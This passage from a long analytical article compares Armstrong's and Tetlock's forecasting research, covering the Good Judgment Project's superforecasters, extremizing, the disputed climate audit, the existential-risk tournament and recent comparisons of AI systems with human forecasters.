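| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite teams (superforecasters) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training cut the error of people working alone by 8%. Teamwork cut it by 18%, and the two together cut it by 28%. In the first week, however, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones. Some "untrained" people had taken scenario training the year before, which would make the benefit of training look smaller.

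People chose which questions to answer, so differences in these raw averages could be partly due to some people choosing easier questions. Mellers and colleagues dealt with this by comparing scores within each question, and the benefits of training and teamwork remained. Besides talking to each other, team members received instruction in how to work together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

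Even with training and teamwork, forecasters' results still depended a lot on chance. One question was whether a clash with government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the organizers counted this as a yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

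### Superforecasters

After the first year, the project took the five best people from each of its 12 experimental conditions, roughly the top 2%, and put these 60 "superforecasters" into five elite teams. Their accuracy held up the following year, although many experts had expected them to regress toward the mean, as people do when luck put them on top. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that their accuracy held up for a second year as well.

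*Superforecasting*, as cited by AI Impacts, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with the roughly 2% expected from luck alone. It also reports a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy in one year and the next across all forecasters. Some of this persistence may come from circumstances, because superforecasters had elite teammates and many other participants kept the same training and working arrangements.

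The superforecasters' lead reflects more than talent. They averaged 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and they had a flattering title and unusually capable teammates. The project did not give the same title and teammates to randomly chosen people, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Tetlock's group proposed testing the effect of labels by telling ordinary forecasters they were "late bloomers."

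In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers and colleagues found that the most accurate forecasters tended to score higher on cognitive ability, open-mindedness and political knowledge. They also spent longer on questions and updated more often. Personal traits, working conditions and behavior together had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, accounting for about 41% of the variation. The role of political knowledge counts slightly against Armstrong, because most of the volunteers already had more than a minimal education.

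### Extremizing

The project's winning algorithm gave more weight to forecasters with better records and to recent forecasts. Then it extremized the result, moving the combined probability away from 50%. A simple way to do this turns a probability *p* into

*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

For a 70% forecast, this gives 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

The reason for extremizing is that forecasters may be cautious because each has only part of the evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent clue that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew both clues should say 84%, which is what the formula gives. If both had found the same clue, 70% would be right and extremizing would make the forecast worse.

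Extremizing therefore helps only when the original average is too cautious. The forecast closer to the true frequency has the better expected Brier score, so moving from 70% to 84% helps only if such events happen more than about 77% of the time. If they happen 85% of the time, extremizing improves the expected score from 0.30 to about 0.26. If they happen 70% of the time, it worsens the score from 0.42 to 0.46. Extremizing also leads to a worse score when an event judged unlikely happens. For a 20% forecast like the one about the China seas, the formula gives 6%, which raises the score from 1.28 to about 1.77 if the event happens.

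In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock and colleagues credit the algorithm with a 35% improvement over a simple average, compared with about 10% each for better recruits, training and working with others. The algorithm helped superforecasters much less. One expert told AI Impacts that later data suggested extremizing had succeeded by chance, so it seems safest to test extremizing on past forecasts before relying on it.

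### Two sets of remedies

Armstrong and the project agree on a lot. Both combine many forecasts and tell people to look at how similar cases turned out. When forecasters recorded which parts of their training they had used, answers that used comparison classes had an average Brier score of 0.17. The next-best technique averaged 0.26. AI Impacts takes these figures from a 2016 paper by Chang and colleagues. These figures are only suggestive, like the evidence for structured analogies, because questions with obvious precedents may be easier to answer.

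Armstrong and Tetlock differ mainly in how much they leave to the forecaster. Armstrong fixes the procedure in advance, and in the structured analogies method the experts don't make the final forecast. Tetlock's project teaches forecasters to consider similar cases but lets them decide how far to depart from the base rate, then uses their scores to find out who does this well.

This also explains their different views on weighting. Armstrong recommends equal weights because a client usually can't tell which expert is best. The project's researchers could tell, because they had scored the same people on dozens of questions. An agency that asks hundreds of short-term questions a year can build such a record, but a company facing its first strike has none, so equal weights or simulated interaction would suit it better.

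Armstrong and Tetlock disagree less about meetings than they seem to. Armstrong warned against face-to-face meetings. The project's teams exchanged articles and arguments online, and each member still gave a separate forecast, which is in some ways closer to Delphi than to a committee. The results are evidence against the idea that forecasters should always work independently, but the project did not compare its teams with Delphi panels or face-to-face meetings.

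### Does lasting skill refute the seer-sucker theory?

Armstrong wrote that seers do not exist and listed previous success among the kinds of expertise that do not predict accuracy. Taken literally, these claims conflict with the results of Tetlock's tournament, where previous success predicted accuracy very well. Training can't fully explain this, because the 60 superforecasters included people from the untrained groups.

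By 2018, however, Armstrong and Green had limited the claim to complex situations in which experts do not get frequent, well-summarized feedback. The tournaments gave forecasters such feedback through Brier scores and leaderboards that showed them how they compared with the best. Mellers and colleagues likened the forecasters' good calibration to that of meteorologists, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who also get clear, repeated feedback.

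The exception is reasonable, but it appeared after the tournament, so the theory can't be credited with predicting the result. The tournament also doesn't show that feedback created the skill, because every participant received it, leaving no comparison group. It does show that scoring forecasts reveals skill. Armstrong's practical warning still applies to the experts most clients meet, who offer credentials and experience instead of a scored record.

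### Experts on long-range questions

The forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, and could not fully score until 2022, are a harder case for Armstrong. Tetlock asked questions on which nobody gets frequent feedback, namely which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years and, in 1997, also which borders would change.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation did clearly better than the other forecasters. On the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.034 against 0.057, a 40% reduction in error. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of proliferating, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for nonspecialists, so their advantage did not come just from raising more alarms. They also beat a base rate calculated with hindsight. On border changes, specialists and nonspecialists did about equally well, scoring 0.097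 and 0.092.

The samples were tiny, with 13 forecasters in the 1988 round (including four proliferation specialists) and 34 in the 1997 round (including 11 proliferation specialists and nine specialists on borders). Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status, so the specialists' advantage depends heavily on those three countries. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and asked them to get through about one country per minute.

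Armstrong could reply that the experts were partly assessing the present, which he had always thought they could do. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and a specialist in 1997 might have known how advanced its program was. This argument is less persuasive for North Korea, which first tested in 2006. If larger studies find the same advantage, feedback can't be the only condition under which expertise helps.

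## How the two are cited in disputes over climate and AI forecasts

In a 2007 paper on climate, a 2013 newspaper column and the 2018 checklists, Armstrong cited *Expert Political Judgment* as evidence that the seer-sucker theory had held up. The book supports his main point and draws on far more forecasts than any study he had in 1980.

Armstrong described Tetlock's book less carefully. In *Global Warming* (2007), Green and Armstrong wrote that newer research showed expert forecasts to be "of no value," and that Tetlock's experts barely beat nonexperts, if at all. But those nonexperts were mostly experts forecasting outside their own fields. In 2018 Armstrong and Green called the comparison group "novices," although the actual novices in Tetlock's study, Berkeley undergraduates, did far worse than the experts. The 2018 reference list marks his book with a code for works whose interpretation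 Armstrong and Green had confirmed, normally by asking the author, so Tetlock may not have objected to their description.

The 2015 and 2018 reviews both cite Tetlock's 2005 book, but neither cites any experiments from his later Good Judgment Project, although its main results on training and teamwork came out in 2014. Armstrong almost certainly knew about the project, since he was on its advisory board, and he and his colleagues thank Mellers, who helped lead it, for reviewing their 2015 paper. The reviews therefore omit the findings that fit Armstrong's advice least well, namely that past accuracy predicts future accuracy and that people who discussed questions in teams did better than people working alone.

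Tetlock referred to Armstrong most clearly in his 2007 comment on the conflict experiment, where he reported that his own data agreed. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) made nearly the same point in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, without mentioning Armstrong. They thought extra knowledge stops improving political and economic forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*, while Armstrong had put the limit at an introductory course.

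### The climate audit

Armstrong's most disputed use of the theory was in the 2007 climate paper. He and Green wanted to know whether governments should rely on the temperature forecasts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. They asked 240 experts which long-term forecasts were the most credible. Of the 51 who gave useful answers, most pointed to the IPCC.

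Green and Armstrong then each read the chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report that evaluates climate models, and spent about an hour scoring it against a list of 140 forecasting principles. They judged 127 of these relevant but found too little information to rate 38. They decided that the IPCC had violated 72 of the remaining 89, 60 of them clearly.

Their argument went roughly like this:

1. In complex, uncertain situations where experts get little feedback, their unaided forecasts are no better than anyone else's. Tetlock's book was their main recent evidence.
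2. Climate models are experts' opinions in mathematical form. If the models contained only physics, they would all give the same answer, and they don't.
3. The IPCC chapter did not show that the models could beat a "no change" forecast on data the modelers had not already used.
4. Until someone shows this, "no change" is the forecast to use.

In a 2007 paper, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong concluded that claims of future warming "have no more credence than saying that it will get colder." They argued that nobody had shown how to forecast the climate, but did not predict that it would stay the same.

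The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt replied that summer in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (2007), a post on the blog RealClimate. He objected most to the second and third steps. Climate models simulate physical processes rather than extrapolate past temperatures. Modelers had tested them on conditions they were not tuned to fit, such as the last ice age, and had forecast the effects of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Schmidt added that the IPCC's earlier projections had already proved more accurate than a forecast of "no change," and that Green and Armstrong had apparently not talked to any of the world's 20 or so modeling groups.

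Schmidt's argument is stronger. Models that disagree about how much the planet will warm can still share the physics that makes warming more likely than cooling. Tetlock's book also gives little support for dismissing models, because formal statistical models forecast better than every group of people he studied. Climate models are a different kind of model, but Tetlock's results don't justify treating them as an expert's hunch.

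Green and Armstrong also cited New Zealand's seasonal temperature forecasts, which were right 48% of the time, no better than chance. But seasonal forecasting is a different task from long-term climate forecasting, and failure at the first does not imply failure at the second, just as a person who is unable to predict whether next Tuesday will be warmer than today can still know that summer will be warmer than winter.

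The count of 72 violations is also limited as evidence, because the audit rated procedures and did not measure accuracy. Only 31 of the 140 principles had strong empirical support, and almost any physical model of the climate would score poorly on the principle of keeping methods simple. Green and Armstrong had both helped develop the rating software, and they were the only raters. Their average scores were nearly identical (−1.37 and −1.35 on a scale from −2 to +2), which mainly shows that two coauthors understood the list in the same way. They invited others to repeat the audit, but nobody had by the time the paper came out.

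Their complaint about insularity was fair, since none of the chapter's 788 references appeared to be about forecasting methods. When governments plan to spend large sums based on a forecast, it is reasonable to ask how it compares with a simple rule.

### Armstrong's answer and the temperature record

Some climate scientists said that the IPCC publishes "projections," not forecasts. Green and Armstrong replied that the IPCC chapter used "forecast" and related words 37 times and "predict" and related words 90 times, and that IPCC authors had recommended the report as a source of forecasts. Their reply is reasonable, because a projection of what will happen under a given level of emissions is a conditional forecast, and policymakers use it as one.

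Armstrong's more substantial answer was a test he ran in 2009 with Green and the astrophysicist Willie Soon. In a 2013 column for The Washington Times, he reported that they had used temperatures from 1850 to 2007 to compare a forecast of no change with a forecast of 0.03°C of warming a year, which he described as the IPCC's projection. At 91 to 100 years ahead, the warming forecast's errors were 12 times as large as those of the no-change forecast.

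This test was unfair to the IPCC because it applied a warming rate meant for a world with modern greenhouse gas emissions to one that had barely industrialized. At 0.03°C a year, the planet would have warmed by 3°C between 1850 and 1950, which the IPCC never suggested. Armstrong and Green also count 58 forecasts made 100 years ahead, but all of them end between 1950 and 2007 and cover largely the same period, so the sample is smaller than it looks.

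The years since 2007 provide a better test because nobody knew the temperatures in advance. In NASA's global temperature record, the decade from 2015 to 2024 was about 0.4°C warmer than the decade from 1998 to 2007. The forecast of 0.03°C a year implies warming of about 0.5°C over the 17 years between those decades, so it missed by roughly 0.1°C. Armstrong's preferred rule of "no change" did worse, missing by 0.4°C. This is the kind of comparison he had asked for, although 17 years is a short time in climate research.

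In the 2013 column, Armstrong also cited 26 earlier environmental alarms that he and his colleagues had identified, including fears of famine in the 1960s and global cooling in the 1970s. He wrote that none of the forecasts had come true. This argument resembles the structured analogies method, except that the people making the argument chose the cases.

### Chimpanzees and intelligence analysts

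People arguing about whom to trust often cite a simplified version of Tetlock's findings, that experts do no better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee. The average expert in *Expert Political Judgment* did slightly better. Gardner and Tetlock objected to cynics who use the result to justify "populist know-nothingism," and pointed out that the better group of experts, the foxes, beat chance and sometimes even simple extrapolation.

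A client should also care more about whether experts beat the assumption that recent trends will continue than about whether they beat chance. Anyone can make that assumption for free, and the average expert did slightly worse than it.

The other popular claim is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts had access to classified information. The columnist David Ignatius published an early version from a leak, and Mellers and colleagues repeated it in 2017, citing a study by Goldstein and colleagues. Misha Yagudin and a coauthor at the research consultancy Arb checked the claim in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) and found that the 30% figure meant something else.

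Goldstein and colleagues compared a prediction market for intelligence analysts with several methods of combining the Good Judgment Project's forecasts. The best method, a weighted and extremized average, beat the analysts' market by about 30%, but it included ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, later confirmed that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters.

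Two other comparisons in the same study suggest that much of the gap came from the method of combining forecasts. When both groups used prediction markets, the project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts. A plain average of the project forecasters' predictions did notably worse than the analysts' market. The analysts' market may have had too few trades to work well, and some analysts were probably answering questions outside their specialties.

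The study is therefore good evidence that careful aggregation improves forecasts, but weak evidence that talented amateurs know more than professionals. Yagudin and colleagues found only one study that compared a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of experts. It was unpublished, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%.

### The existential-risk tournament

People who argue about AI cite Tetlock more than Armstrong. AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, drew its advice on forecasting largely from Tetlock's two projects. (Stuart Armstrong, who studied predictions about AI, is a different person from J. Scott Armstrong.)

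In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) summarizes the results.

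Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But individual participants did not beat forecasts of "no change" or a simple extension of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat "no change" but not the trend.

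Armstrong could have claimed most of these results as support. The public did badly, specialists did no better than skilled generalists, simple rules did well, and combining forecasts helped a lot. The results are more mixed for Tetlock. The superforecasters matched specialists in the specialists' own fields but, despite their record in earlier tournaments, did not outperform them.

Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

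| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave Olympiad gold almost four times the probability that superforecasters did, but this would barely show in a Brier score because both groups had effectively said it would not happen. If it is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get about 1.91 and the experts about 1.67, where 2 is the worst possible score.

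The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts may therefore have done better on AI because they were more optimistic about their own fields, not because they knew more about AI. If their knowledge did help, that would count against Armstrong, because AI is a complex subject and progress in it is a clear case of change.

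This also shows that the Golden Rule's advice to be conservative is hard to apply. Forecasting less change worked better for hydrogen and carbon capture but worse for AI, and forecasters had to decide in 2022 which kind of case they faced.

AI forecasts have continued to follow the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Armstrong had advised clients to avoid experts with a personal stake in the outcome, which here would have excluded some of the best forecasts. The leaders probably knew things that outsiders did not, but they also had reasons to sound optimistic whatever they knew, so their success in one fast-moving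 period is not a good reason to drop the advice.

The organizers had hoped to learn whose views on long-term risks deserve more trust, but participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. A good forecasting record therefore can't yet settle the argument about whether AI threatens human survival. More answers will be known in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

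### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have also begun to compete in these tournaments. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested language models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models appeared to beat the general crowd but did significantly worse than a group of top forecasters.

The gap between AI systems and superforecasters closed within about a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several AI systems now have scores statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' on ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test of people and AI systems.

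Metaculus found much the same. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. On a scale where 0 means a tie and negative numbers mean the professionals won, the AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last two differences are too small to show which team was better. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system.

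Choosing which AI systems to combine also made a large difference. A team of all 274 systems scored −12.08, far worse than the team of the best ten. This shows how much equal weighting can worsen a group's forecasts when many members are weak and past scores could have identified the best.

Not everyone accepts that AI has caught up. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market's current price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or AI, had convincingly beaten that price. The superforecasters' median was one of the two that came closest. A forecaster could do well on these questions by copying the price, so equal scores on them are weak evidence of equal skill. The Metaculus results suggest the broader conclusion is right anyway.

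Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticizes the institute's summary of a February survey about when AI would overtake superforecasters, and argues for combining superforecasters with AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. Robert de Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, has the opposite interest. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he withdrew his view from a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

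These results fit Armstrong's preference for procedures over personal judgment, though they do not test his claim about human experts. An AI forecaster can apply the same procedure to thousands of questions, and researchers can measure how well it works, as Armstrong wanted for any method. The results also mean that Tetlock's superforecasters are no longer clearly the best forecasters available, which researchers needed tournaments like his to discover.

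Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions, and asks whether it can also handle conditional ones, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Governments need answers to such questions when they choose a policy. Conditional questions are harder to score, because only one party wins and nobody sees what would have happened if the other had won. The IPCC's projections have the same problem, since the world follows only one path of emissions.
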